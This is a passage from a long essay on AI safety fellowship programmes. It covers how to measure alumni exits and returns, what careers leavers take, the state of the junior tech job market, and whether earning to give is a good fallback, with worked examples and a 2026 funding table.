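| Unfunded independent researcher | 8 | No | No | Yes |
| Between jobs | 7 | No | No | Yes |
| **Exit rate** | **100** | **15%** | **30%** | **45%** |

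Counting five more groups as exits triples the exit rate, even though no one changes jobs. Donors add 5 percentage points, doctoral students 6, volunteers 4, unfunded researchers 8 and job-seekers 7. Leaving job-seekers out of the calculation, as official unemployment statistics leave out people who are not looking for work, would give an exit rate of 30 out of 93, or 32%, under the main-work rule.

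### Why a snapshot cannot show who will return

Even a programme that uses the main-work rule can't tell from one survey whether a person has left for good, because it can only know an exit was temporary once the person comes back.

In another invented cohort, all 100 people count as in the field on the last day of training, and all are followed for three years. In the first year, 30 people leave. In the second, 12 more leave and 10 of the original 30 return. In the third, another 6 leave for the first time, 8 people return, and 2 of those who returned in the second year leave again.

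| | End of year 1 | End of year 2 | End of year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the field now (snapshot rate) | 30% | 32% | 32% |
| Have left at least once | 30% | 42% | 48% |
| Have returned, as a share of those who ever left | 0% | 24% | 38% |

After three years, almost half of the cohort have left at some point, and 18 of those 48 people have come back. The snapshot shows only about a third as having left, and makes it look as if little has happened since the first year.

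Yearly snapshots do not solve the problem. A different cohort could lose 30 people in the first year and 2 more in the second, with nobody ever returning, and its snapshots would also be 30%, 32% and 32%. To tell the two cohorts apart, the programme has to link each person's answers from one year to the next. Even linked yearly answers would miss someone who left in February and was back by November, so the survey should ask for the month of each move.

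The return rate of 38% is also too low, because many of the leavers have had little time to return. Of the 30 who left in the first year, 16 (53%) had come back by the end of the third. Of the 12 who left in the second year, 2 had come back, and of the 6 who left in the third, none had. A programme with many recent leavers will appear to have few returns. A better measure is the share who return within a fixed time after leaving, such as two years.

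### People who drop out of sight

Programmes lose track of people. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients stop coming to check-ups, and they handle it with survival analysis. This method uses each person's data up to the last time they were observed, and doesn't count them as having stayed or left after that.

The standard version, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, works one period at a time. If *n* people are still in view and have not yet left at the start of a period, and *d* of them leave during it, the share who stay through that period is 1 − *d*/*n*. Multiplying these shares together gives the estimated share who have never left:

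(1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × (1 − *d*₃/*n*₃)

Suppose that in the first invented cohort, half of the 70 people still in the field after a year stop answering emails and delete their LinkedIn profiles. Of the 35 who can still be tracked, 6 leave in the second year and 3 in the third. The share who have never left is then 70/100 × 29/35 × 26/29 = 52%, so 48% have left at least once, which is the correct figure for the whole cohort.

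Simpler methods give wrong estimates. The programme would count 39 leavers out of 100 if it assumed that the 35 missing people stayed, and 74 if it assumed that they all left. Dropping them from the sample gives 39 out of 65, or 60%, which is too high because it excludes 35 people who are known to have stayed through the first year.

The same method works for returns, with time measured from when each person leaves. In the full cohort, it estimates that half of all leavers return within about two years, compared with 38% from the simple count.

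The method gives the right answer here because the missing people in the example leave at the same rate as everyone else. Among real alumni, non-response bias would probably make the estimated share of leavers too low. A programme can check this by choosing a few of the missing people at random and trying much harder to find them, through old mentors or co-authors if necessary. If 8 out of 10 are in other careers, the programme can roughly estimate the error.

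### Comparing people on either side of the cut-off

Following alumni shows how many leave, but not how many more would have left without the training. To estimate that, Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above an admission cut-off with applicants just below it. The two groups should be nearly the same in ability and motivation, so a jump in later career outcomes at the cut-off is probably due to the programme. Researchers plot the outcome against the application score, fit a line on each side of the cut-off and measure the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt used this kind of comparison in 2018 to study early-career research grants.

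Thomas-Walters proposes full-time AI safety work 18 months after the admission decision as the main outcome, with publications second. Researchers could find both without a survey. If 60% of applicants just above the admission cutoff were in safety work, compared with 50% of those just below it, admission would have raised that share by about 10 percentage points, though the programme could truthfully advertise a 60% placement rate. The study would also show what narrowly rejected applicants do next, which no programme has published.

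The comparison works only if small differences in score mean very little. Thomas-Walters cites data on 60 junior safety researchers whose promise a senior researcher rated early on and again later. The average rating barely changed, but individual ratings often moved by a point or more on a ten-point scale, and one of the two strongest performers had at first seemed below average. But a commenter who had run technical hiring rounds warned that panels can drift until the same score means different things to different members, which would make it risky to combine rounds.

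This is difficult to try with MATS, the obvious place for it. According to *MATS fellow selection*, each mentor's group assessed its own applicants until summer 2026, the first round with a centralised review. Older cohorts therefore have no common score to compare, and 18-month outcomes for the 2026 applicants will not exist until about autumn 2027.

The 2026 process has no single cut-off either. About 600 applicants scored high enough to reach the last stage, but mentors almost never ranked those near the bottom of that group. Just making the top 600 therefore hardly improved an applicant's chance of a place, so comparing people just above and just below that line would reveal almost nothing about the fellowship. It would be more useful to compare the last people each mentor accepted with the first people on the waiting list.

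Cohort size is a bigger obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, a simple comparison needs nearly 400 people in each group. A discontinuity design needs more, because people far from the cut-off contribute little to the estimate. A single round of ARENA or LASR has far fewer people than that. Even if MATS compared all of the about 120 people who received offers in 2026 with all of the about 63 on the waiting list, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 22 points or more. Thomas-Walters agrees that most programmes are too small to do this alone and suggests pooling them. Pooling would give an average effect but would not show which programme works. If a small study found no significant difference, that would not show that the training is useless.

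Many rejected applicants also reapply, so some who fall just below the cutoff in one round will get in later. Others will join a different fellowship. Both would shrink the measured gap, because the study would be comparing MATS now with MATS a year later, or with LASR, rather than with no training.

Consent is another problem, because applicants gave their details so that a programme could decide whether to admit them, and studying their careers is a different purpose. Thomas-Walters says a programme would need either new consent or a documented legitimate-interests assessment, a data-protection procedure for justifying the use of personal data without consent. Researchers should also work from records without names and report nothing about individuals. Asking past applicants for consent brings back the problem of people who don't reply, so a consent checkbox on future application forms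 would be better.

A commenter who has worked with ML4Good raised a different objection. They said ML4Good can adjust the size of a cohort to fit the number of applicants who meet a fixed standard, and that it runs each bootcamp mostly for the best three people. Comparing the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth wouldn't measure the effect on those three. Thomas-Walters accepted that the design measures an effect only at the cut-off, but argued that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to reach AI safety without help. For studying exits, applicants near the cut-off may well be the more interesting group, since they have fewer other ways into the field and more reason to give up, but a programme shouldn't apply the result to its whole cohort.

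### Shared records and a minimum report

Much of the information needed to track people already exists, but it is scattered across programmes. *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please* (Singh, 2026) describes recruiting for a programme by asking a contact at each organisation for its applicant list, searching each spreadsheet by hand and exporting the promising names. An older attempt to pool such information was a general survey of people interested in improving humanity's long-term prospects. Its results went to more than 150 organisations and individuals who were hiring or looking for co-founders, according to *Fill out this census*, a call for responses to a later version about AI risk.

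Kairos is building a permanent version called Talent Commons, a database in which programmes share information about participants and job applicants who consent. Kairos is testing it with several organisations in the United States and hopes it will eventually track the impact of training programmes as well. People can see everything on their profile, add to it or opt out at any time. Kairos' job advertisement *Head of Talent Operations* lists MATS, GovAI and Horizon, a US policy fellowship, as examples of programmes that would share leads, and gives tracking placement outcomes as one of the duties.

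Kairos's Talent Commons database could show when one person has attended four programmes, so that the four don't each count the same career as a separate success. It is less likely to identify exits, because its main purpose is to help people get hired in AI safety, and someone who has settled into a finance job may stop updating their profile or delete it. Unless Kairos checks old profiles against other sources, the database will over-represent people who are still attached to the field, as alumni surveys do.

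Programmes can get high response rates if they try. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports a 100% response to an anonymous end-of-course survey, because students had to confirm that they had completed it before they received their stipend. This works only while the programme still owes people money, though it could hold back a small payment until they answer a survey a year later. Malengo, which supports Ugandan students in Germany, surveys its students twice a year and got answers from 89% of them in September 2025, but these were current students, who are easier to reach than alumni. Kabakoo, which runs an upskilling programme outside AI safety, followed learners for up to 32 months and compared them with people it had screened but not yet trained.

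A useful minimum report would not need a new database or a large budget. It would contain:

- the number of people who started and finished, and what they were doing before;
- a definition of an exit, fixed before the cohort began, with a rule for each of the awkward cases above;
- everyone's status 6, 18 and 36 months after training, with donors, doctoral students, volunteers, unfunded researchers and job-seekers on separate lines;
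- the number of people the programme could not trace, and the lowest and highest exit rates that they make possible;
- the number who have ever left and the number who have returned, based on the month of each move;
- the same 18-month check for narrowly rejected applicants who agreed to it.

Whoever classifies the careers should not know which people the programme admitted. Small programmes should report several cohorts together, because in a class of 30, every classmate would recognise the one person listed at a hedge fund.

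## What jobs do people take when they leave?

Nobody has published what share of leavers go into software, finance, academia or other work, and the surveys so far could not have shown it. The analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey uses four employer types (AI safety, frontier lab, government and academia), so someone at a bank or an online shop fits none of them. The available evidence is a few first-person accounts, mostly by people who never did a fellowship, and general data about the occupations they went into.

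### Richard Möhn's move into software

The fullest account of leaving is Richard Möhn's *I'm leaving AI alignment*. Möhn worked independently and stopped in March 2020, before MATS or BlueDot Impact existed, so this case may not be typical of today's fellows.

Möhn had a bachelor's degree in computer science and lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan. Möhn's attempt to work in AI alignment began in April 2016 with a year as a research student at the local university, experimenting with ways to interrupt programs that learn from rewards. Möhn also spent much of that year applying for jobs and internships at alignment organisations, and an application could take up to a week. From April 2017, Möhn worked part-time to earn a living and used the remaining hours to write code that might impress employers. One project was a planning algorithm intended to persuade the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative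 to hire Möhn. Another improved a program by Ought, a research group that had turned Möhn down, but neither project led to a job.

Around the start of 2019, Möhn gave up the part-time job, and over the following year the alignment researcher Paul Christiano paid for nine months of Möhn's research. The $5,000 a month Möhn had settled on also had to cover social insurance and savings for the gaps between grants. When the money ran out, two grantmaking funds turned Möhn down, and Möhn thought the results had not been strong enough for Christiano to continue. AI Safety Camp had accepted Möhn for its 2020 camp in Toronto and chosen Möhn's proposal for one of the teams, but Möhn could not find the money to live on from March to May.

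The other reasons were related to the lack of funding. Möhn had too few relationships with people who could vouch for the work, partly from living in Kagoshima, far from the research hubs, and, for family reasons, did not want to move. Möhn also knew less maths and machine learning than most young alignment researchers. Möhn needed funding to have the time to fix either problem. Part-time work and more study were still possible, but after four years of doing "what I should do", Möhn wanted to do something fun.

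It is hard to say whether Möhn left by choice or for lack of a role. In the comments on *I'm leaving AI alignment*, Möhn thought more funding would probably have kept the research going, and wished a patient mentor had been available for a weekly call in early 2016.

One commenter suggested working as a machine-learning engineer anywhere for a year or two before joining a safety team, and thought that for most people this would have almost as much impact as joining straight from university. Möhn agreed, and after leaving had considered spending three months building machine-learning skills and then applying for such jobs, to return to alignment later. But the Covid pandemic had begun and Möhn didn't want to risk losing income, so Möhn instead got a software engineering job as soon as possible. Möhn considered the job high-impact, though it apparently had nothing to do with existential risk.

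Möhn kept some ties to the field, and coordinated applications for the fifth AI Safety Camp from October 2020 to January 2021. Möhn may since have returned to paid work in operations. Ashgro, a charity that handles accounts, grants and staff matters for AI safety projects, published a job advertisement that names "Richard" as the new hire's manager. Text from that advertisement appears on Möhn's LessWrong profile.

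### Software engineering

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median wage of American software developers at about $133,000 in May 2024. Beginners earn less, as do most developers in other countries. Still, the US median is more than twice the annual equivalent of the $4,800 a month that MATS paid its fellows in summer 2023.

Some people find time for AI safety around a software job. Möhn did alignment projects alongside part-time work for much of 2017 and 2018. A commenter on Möhn's post gave up on alignment research in about 2004 or 2005, believing they were not cut out for it, and later started a PhD. In 2011 their wife was ill and could not work, so they dropped out and became a software engineer at a startup. Discovering they were good at the job gave them a confidence they had never had, and in 2017 they resumed alignment research as an unpaid hobby.

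Others have less energy to spare. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* is by a Canadian who studied some statistics and calculus "on a very part-time basis" while working as a developer, but was extremely burnt out from coding by early 2023, before trying to move into AI policy.

MATS's scoring formula for summer 2026 gives a rough idea of how much ordinary software skills count towards returning to AI safety. On the empirical research track, research skills made up 50% of an applicant's score, machine-learning engineering 17.5%, soft skills 15%, general software engineering 10.5% and maths 7%. An organisation hiring an engineer would choose different weights from those of this one fellowship. But they fit the experience of Möhn, whose strengths in software and professional work mattered less than the gaps in maths, machine learning and research.

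### Quantitative finance

Quantitative finance means using mathematics and software to trade. Official statistics do not separate quantitative traders from other financial specialists, and bonuses make up much of their pay, so there is no figure comparable to the one for developers. Leading firms generally pay far more than developers earn.

The most detailed account of the work comes from someone who had not trained in AI safety before taking the job. In the blog post *Story*, alfredclwong (2025) describes joining Optiver, a high-frequency trading firm, after studying maths and then engineering at Cambridge. A friend referred them, and Optiver offered them a place in a graduate intake that started six months later. Until then they interned at a hedge fund, where they helped build signals for a currency-trading strategy. At Optiver they were soon trading their own product on the main European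 index options desk. They traded on screen during market hours and did research late in the evening. They burned out, became disillusioned with parts of the role and the company, and left after about 18 months.

Finance jobs don't always involve AI. eFinancialCareers (2023) interviewed Mao, a computer science graduate who had focused on AI at university and spent three months on a language research team at Meta. Mao then became a quantitative software developer at DRW, a Chicago trading firm. The job was unrelated to AI, and Mao found it more stimulating than the work at Meta.

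No fellowship alumnus seems to have published an account of leaving AI safety for a trading firm. *Bottlenecks in AI safety opportunities for impact* (2026) describes the nearest case, a move in the other direction by someone who had been a quantitative trader for two years and did MATS on sabbatical that summer. The trader expected for most of the programme to go back to trading, but stayed in safety after a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face made the risks seem much more urgent. The trader reports knowing various extremely competent people who have moved into the field and nobody who has moved the opposite way.

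That observation covers only one person's acquaintances and comes from a post written to recruit people from competitive industries. People who leave for a trading firm also have little reason to announce it on a safety forum. It is still a reason to doubt that fellows leave for finance in large numbers.

Finance may well recruit more people before they train in AI safety than after. According to the same post, most mathematically strong students at Cambridge hear about quantitative finance in their first year. Internship applications open before most of them hear about opportunities in AI safety, and a summer internship looks like a low-commitment option. By the end, some have been offered a well-paid, high-status job that they enjoy. These students could have become safety researchers, but they do not count as exits.

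The author thinks traders have skills AI safety badly needs, such as building and running things under pressure and with little supervision. Those skills would plausibly help someone found an organisation, but it is less obvious that a few years on a trading desk would improve anyone's research on AI systems.

### Machine-learning engineering outside safety

People who become machine-learning engineers stay closest to technical safety work, since they train and debug the same kinds of model. One MATS alumnus who had left such a job for the fellowship thought they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying. The old job involved deeper software work and harder technical problems, while work at MATS was faster and higher-level.

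It can be hard to get in, even with a strong background. After leaving Optiver, alfredclwong worked through ARENA's course material independently, did a project on how a small neural network plays the board game Othello, and replicated several research papers. They then found the job market crowded, and a contact told them they would first need a public profile, a portfolio and a network. Two referrals led to interviews. One, with a code-generation startup in San Francisco, went badly. The other, with a drug discovery company in London, reached the final round, where the company decided alfredclwong lacked the experience for a mid-level role. They were still looking in October 2025.

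Some machine-learning jobs outside safety are at the frontier labs. Among the alumni who told MATS they worked on AI capabilities, one described their work as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic" and another was on Anthropic's pretraining team. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns from huge amounts of text. If an exit is judged by the purpose of someone's main work, the first case is ambiguous and the second is probably an exit, even though Anthropic also employs many safety researchers.

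### Other research and earlier professions

A postdoctoral job requires a PhD, which only 20% of respondents to MATS's 2024 survey had. The rest would first need to spend several years as students. Academia also pays much less than software. In the 2025 fiscal year, the US National Institutes of Health set its stipend for new postdocs on training grants at $62,232, less than half the median developer's wage.

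Academics practise the research skills that make up half of a MATS score, but how much those skills count depends on their field. MATS multiplied applicants' research scores by 1.0 if their experience directly matched the projects they applied for, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it was distant. An excellent researcher in a distant field could lose up to 20 points out of 100. Academic jobs leave some room for outside interests, as they did for the postdoc in MATS's 2024 survey, but a supervisor may not welcome a long period of unrelated work. One alumnus said that leaving for a while to do something unrelated to their PhD had slightly harmed their relationship with their supervisor.

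The simplest option is to go back to an old job. It requires no new qualification and pays roughly what it did before, and some people on leave or sabbatical never gave theirs up. The trader who stayed in safety thinks people from competitive industries can usually get their old job or an equivalent back within 6 to 12 months, which seems reasonable for an experienced trader with good references. Going back is less helpful for someone like the Canadian developer, whose old profession burnt them out, or for someone who went into AI safety straight from university and has no old job.

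### Is the fallback easy to get?

*Is there a structural mismatch between EA-aligned talent and opportunities?* (10jwahl, 2026) argues that careers with high earning potential are often just as competitive and as demanding about credentials as jobs at the organisations that rejected people. This contradicts some career advice, which treats a well-paid job in technology or finance as available to anyone who fails to get into AI safety. The argument is good for trading firms and the largest technology companies, but weaker for someone who needs a salary to live on and doesn't plan to donate much of it, because many more employers can offer that.

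But by late 2026 ordinary software jobs were also hard for beginners to get. In *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, Hollingsworth and Forster (2026) of the Associated Press put unemployment among recent American graduates in computer science and computer engineering at about 7.1%. Graduates in philosophy and art history had higher employment rates. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) gathers figures that help explain how vacancies can rise while young developers struggle.

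| US measure | Figure | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development job listings | Up almost 15%, but still about 27.5% below pre-pandemic levels | Since late February 2025 | Tech Times UK |
| Senior roles, as a share of the growth in those listings | 71% | May 2025 to May 2026 | Tech Times UK |
| Jobs with AI in the title, as a share of the same growth | 37%, overlapping with senior roles | May 2025 to May 2026 | Tech Times UK |
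| Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 | Down nearly 20% | Since 2024 | Tech Times UK |
| Employment of workers in their early 20s in occupations exposed to AI | 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed fields | Unstated | Hollingsworth and Forster |

The second-to-last row measures an actual fall among young developers, while the last row measures a gap between groups of occupations.

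AI is probably part of the explanation, since employers now want people who can supervise AI tools and catch their mistakes, and experienced staff are better at this. Nobody has established how much AI contributes. Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and the number of recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering tripled in a decade, to about 362,000 in 2024.

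Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026 and postgraduate enrolment by more than 10%. Over two years, the falls were 18.4% and 27.1%. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows total undergraduate enrolment up 0.6%, so students were not simply avoiding college. These figures are preliminary, and they measure students' expectations about jobs better than they measure vacancies. The undergraduates who chose another subject this autumn would not have competed for graduate jobs until about 2030, so their choice does not help anyone looking for a job now.

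How good the fallback is therefore depends heavily on what a trainee did before training. A software engineer with eight years' experience who takes five weeks off for ARENA can probably find another engineering job. Safety and software employers both prefer senior people, so a 22-year-old who went from a degree to a fellowship is more likely to need a fallback and will often have worse options.

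Recent experience with language models may help people who leave AI safety find work. Hollingsworth and Forster describe a Tulane University student who sent out hundreds of job applications and got almost no response. At an engineering conference, he talked about a group project on an AI-powered search tool, and a civil engineering firm hired him to promote AI to its staff. A year later he moved to an AI startup. Universities report that smaller businesses that want help working out what to do with AI make up a growing share of the employers that hire their graduates. A fellow who has spent three months testing language models would have plenty to offer these businesses, though the jobs are unlikely to pay as much as those at the largest technology companies.

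Foreign trainees in the United States may be unable to take this route. They generally need an employer to sponsor an H-1B work visa, and many smaller companies have no staff who know how to do this. The Trump administration is also seeking to raise the fee to more than $100,000. One Kenyan graduate told the Associated Press that interviewers went quiet when they learned he would need sponsorship. After sending hundreds of applications, he started his own software company.

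Comparable figures on graduate hiring at trading firms are scarce. Timing is also an obstacle there, because firms recruit graduates in annual rounds and fill many places from internships. A fellow who finishes in August and only then considers trading may have missed the current round, and even with an offer may not start earning for months.

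## When is earning to give a good fallback?

People who leave AI safety for a well-paid job can still help by funding other people's work. Earning to give means taking or keeping such a job to donate a large part of the income. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* cites two early examples. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, urged people in the 18th century to gain, save and give all they could, and Friedrich Engels went into textile management to support Karl Marx while Marx wrote *Das Kapital*.

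The modern version of earning to give comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Its early members tended to assume that a donor could pay someone else to do the work. That is roughly true of handing out mosquito nets, but much less so of research or management jobs that need unusual judgement and are hard to supervise. As rich donors joined the movement, capable people became scarcer than money, and some members came to think that only 10% or 15% of the movement should earn to give.

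The reputation of earning to give then suffered badly when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. 80,000 Hours admits in *Our mistakes* that it had held him up as a positive example of earning to give.

80,000 Hours now says that earning to give isn't usually the best way to have an impact, but that many people should consider it. Earning to give may be the best option for people who are an excellent fit for a high-earning career and have nothing equally good available, people who already have such a job and don't want to change, and people who have looked for direct work and found nothing suitable. Many trainees are in the last group. But 80,000 Hours also favours earning to give more for causes that lack money than for causes that lack people, and AI safety employers mostly say they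 lack people.

### An ordinary job with occasional gifts is not a plan

80,000 Hours reserves "earning to give" for people who take a harmless job that pays more than they would otherwise earn and donate much of the extra, typically 20–50% of their total salary. An engineer who gives $500 a year to a safety organisation doesn't meet this definition. The money should go to effective organisations that could do more with it.

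A fallback plan needs a target income, a share to donate, recipients and a review date, all of which are easier to set before the first pay cheque arrives. A developer might decide to earn at least $130,000, give 20% by monthly transfer to one fund and one small project, and look at safety vacancies again in 18 months. Without a target income and a share to donate, nobody can say whether the donations would do more good than another year of applying for safety jobs. The review date matters because the plan is a second choice, and the reasons for it may disappear.

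### Comparing a donation with a safety job

The comparison uses three quantities:

- *p*, the chance of getting a safety job after a year of looking;
- Δ, how much more good the person would do in that job each year than the next candidate, expressed as the donation to AI safety that would do the same amount of good;
- *D*, the extra amount the person would donate each year from a better-paid job.

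A person should keep looking for a safety job if the value of looking, *p* × Δ, is larger than the value of earning to give, *D*. This assumes that they can't do both. Someone who can apply in the evenings while earning to give loses little by trying, and only has to compare Δ with *D* if an offer arrives.

Take a software engineer who earns $133,000, the 2024 median for American developers, and gives 20%. *D* is $26,600.

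The trader's figures come from a real career decision. In *Could this be an unusually good time to Earn To Give?*, The Sailor (2025) describes four years as a military officer and a plausible chance of a £250,000 job in finance. One commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, subtracted about £95,000 for tax and £45,000 for living costs, which left about £110,000. Another pointed out that British donations are tax-deductible, so someone living on £45,000 could donate £185,000 and pay about £20,000 in tax. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, *D* is about $240,000. This trader is unusually committed and gives away 74% of their salary. One who gave 20% would donate $65,000.

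The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform where donors choose among public project proposals, gives a recent figure for the cost of bringing one person into the field. By 1 November 2026, BlueDot Impact had made 95 career transition grants worth $5.65 million, or about $59,000 each, to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Funding a researcher for a year costs more. Abramovitch, who now leads a small fund on Manifund, said under The Sailor's post that £110,000 generally buys less than one full-time employee at a safety organisation, because salary is only part of the cost. The table assumes $200,000 per researcher-year.

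| | Software engineer | Quantitative trader |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $133,000 | $325,000 |
| Share donated | 20% | 74% |
| Yearly donation (*D*) | $26,600 | $240,000 |
| Career transition grants it would fund | 0.4 | 4 |
| Researcher-years it would fund | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Δ needed to match the donation if *p* is 10% | $266,000 | $2.4 million |
| Δ needed to match the donation if *p* is 50% | $53,000 | $480,000 |

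Some employers match their staff's donations, which would double *D* and the Δ needed to match it.

Older examples make donations look more powerful. 80,000 Hours compares a Google engineer who earns $250,000 and donates half with a non-profit chief executive who earns $65,000, a salary based on a 2012 survey. The engineer's $125,000 would pay almost two such chief executives, but it would cover only a little over half the cost assumed here for one safety researcher.

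### Why the next candidate usually decides the result

Few people have tried to estimate Δ. In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) estimated that an early-career safety researcher does as much good as someone donating $5.1 million a year to charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes. Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, later warned that the post had given a forecasting group's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 0.75% instead of 25%, and that other numbers were probably wrong too. Hazem stood by the post only as a demonstration of what a set of sceptical assumptions implies.

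The $5.1 million can't serve as Δ in any case, because it compares safety work with donations to global health. Anyone who thinks safety research is that valuable should also highly value donations that fund it. A commenter likewise argued that, on these assumptions, giving far less than $1 million to AI safety would do more good than giving $5 million to GiveWell's charities.

Two of Hazem's inputs are still useful because they don't depend on how dangerous AI is. From data on Norwegian academics, Hazem assumed that new researchers produce 30% as much as the average researcher in their first two years, 70% in the next two and 80% after that. Hazem also guessed that 30% of a new researcher's contribution would be lost if they didn't take the job. A new researcher would therefore add 9% of an average researcher-year (30% of 30%) in each of the first two years, which is worth $18,000 if a researcher-year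 costs $200,000. On these numbers, even a guaranteed safety job would do less good in those years than the engineer's donation.

This result depends on whether another $200,000 produces another average researcher-year. If employers can't find enough suitable researchers or people to supervise them, much of the extra money will sit unused or go to weaker projects. If it takes $2 million in donations to get one more researcher-year, every job is worth ten times as much in donations.

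The next table gives *p* × Δ for two invented people. The new researcher has Hazem's 9% and a 10% chance of a job. The experienced researcher has average productivity, a 30% chance of a job, and would be hard to replace, so 80% of their work would be lost if they didn't take the job.

| Value of looking for a safety job | If $200,000 buys a researcher-year | If it takes $2 million |
|---|---|---|
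| New researcher | $1,800 | $18,000 |
| Experienced researcher | $48,000 | $480,000 |

The new researcher should donate if they can earn as much as the engineer, however scarce researchers are. The experienced researcher should look for a safety job if the alternative is donating the engineer's $26,600. If they could donate the trader's $240,000 instead, they should do that if a researcher-year costs $200,000, but look for a safety job if it costs $2 million.

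Across these examples, Δ ranges from $18,000 to $1.6 million, a much wider range than *p* or *D*, so it usually decides the result. It depends mostly on who would otherwise take the job and whether money can buy more of the same work. Inexperienced researchers have a weaker case for holding out, since the people just above and below a hiring cut-off tend to be similar. The case is much stronger for a senior research manager whose post would otherwise stay empty.

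The one-year comparison leaves out the later work of new researchers who become senior, so it can undervalue a first job. This matters less to people who expect AI to transform research within a few years.

A person can estimate Δ more directly by asking. 80,000 Hours suggests asking the organisations one most admires whether they would prefer, say, $30,000 a year or another member of staff. A mentor who has supervised the person's research, or an employer who has just made them an offer, could give a useful answer. A stranger's answer is much less informative because it may only be polite.

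Δ can also be negative. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risk from advanced AI, commented under Hazem's post that the hard part of safety work is making sure it helps at all. Poor research takes up attention, and exaggerated results encourage false hope. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, thought that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. But a donation that pays for the same research does the same harm, so their objection is a reason to donate instead only if the donor chooses projects more carefully than an employee chooses a job.

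### Should donating be the default?

Some people in effective altruism think the movement has overcorrected and that most of its members should earn to give. They see hundreds of applicants competing for each post and doubt that the person hired will do much better than the runner-up would have. On this view, people should do whatever work pays them most and donate to pay specialists.

Career progress also raises donations faster than it raises income. Someone who takes home $70,000 and spends $60,000 can give $10,000. If their take-home pay doubles to $140,000 and their spending stays the same, they can give $80,000.

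Replaceability can also be a reason to earn to give. One commenter advised The Sailor to take the finance job because whoever took it instead would probably donate little of the salary. A safety organisation's next-choice candidate, by contrast, would at least be trying to make AI safer.

Even supporters of this view sometimes make an exception for AI safety, arguing that it needs very good people whom money alone can't provide. They also often concede that people misjudge their own ability, and so should test themselves against the job market before giving up on direct work. That makes earning to give a sensible second plan, though not necessarily a first one. The Sailor similarly recommended finance only to people without a clear path into alignment or governance work.

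The objections to earning to give come mainly from people who expect AI to change the economy very soon. They argue that employees of AI companies will soon have billions of dollars to give away, which would make an engineer's donations negligible. They also point out that a few very rich people give most of the money, so an ordinary salary is the wrong way to raise a large sum. Finally, they think AI could take over an ordinary technology job within two to six years, ending the salary that funds the donations.

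A short earning window greatly reduces total donations. Over two to six years, the engineer would give between $53,000 and $160,000 and the trader between $480,000 and $1.4 million. Time spent getting hired also takes up a larger share of a short window. If someone has three years to earn and spends the first getting into a trading firm, they lose a third of their planned donations.

But automation could end junior safety research just as quickly, since much of it is writing code and running experiments. A short window therefore shrinks both *p* × Δ and *D*, and doesn't clearly favour the safety job. It does make it more important what position a person ends up in. A job that teaches someone to manage people or work closely with the newest AI systems may leave them better placed than one that only pays well.

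Nobody knows how long earning to give will remain viable, and the recent fall in jobs for young developers doesn't settle the question. People who don't expect rapid change can reasonably plan to donate over a normal career. Those who do should expect to donate for only a few years and be wary of spending long on extra qualifications just to earn more.

Small donations can still do good even though a few people give most of the money. Seven founders of the AI company Anthropic have promised more money than a million engineers could give in a year, but a $59,000 career grant does the same good whoever pays for it. A small donor's impact depends on whether someone richer would have paid for the grant anyway.

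### How scarce is money for AI safety in late 2026?

Funding for AI safety was once very scarce. According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, total spending in 2017 was about $9 million, so a $100,000 donation was more than 1% of it. In 2026, the same donation would be about 0.005% of what the main funders expect to give. The table shows Manifund's estimates as of 1 November 2026.

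| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not stated | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
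| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | About $17 million | About $53 million |
| **Total** | **About $570 million** | **About $1.85 billion** |

The totals are rough. Some money appears twice because funders give to each other, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, including pandemics. The OpenAI Foundation had not published the list of AI grants it said in June it was finalising. But the funders in the middle of the table have also grown quickly, so the increase doesn't depend on the two largest.

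More money is probably coming. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also matches employees' gifts of shares. If 1% of the founders' $112 billion went to AI safety each year, that would add $1.1 billion, well over half of the 2026 total.

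None of this money is certain. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and global health and animal charities are also hoping for donations. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to give their fortunes away.

The size of the pledges also depends on the share price. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put Anthropic's valuation at $380 billion in February 2026. That means it roughly quadrupled in nine months, and it could fall as fast. Pollard reports that the AI sector's volatility, including recent turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia, makes sceptics doubt how much money there will be to give away.

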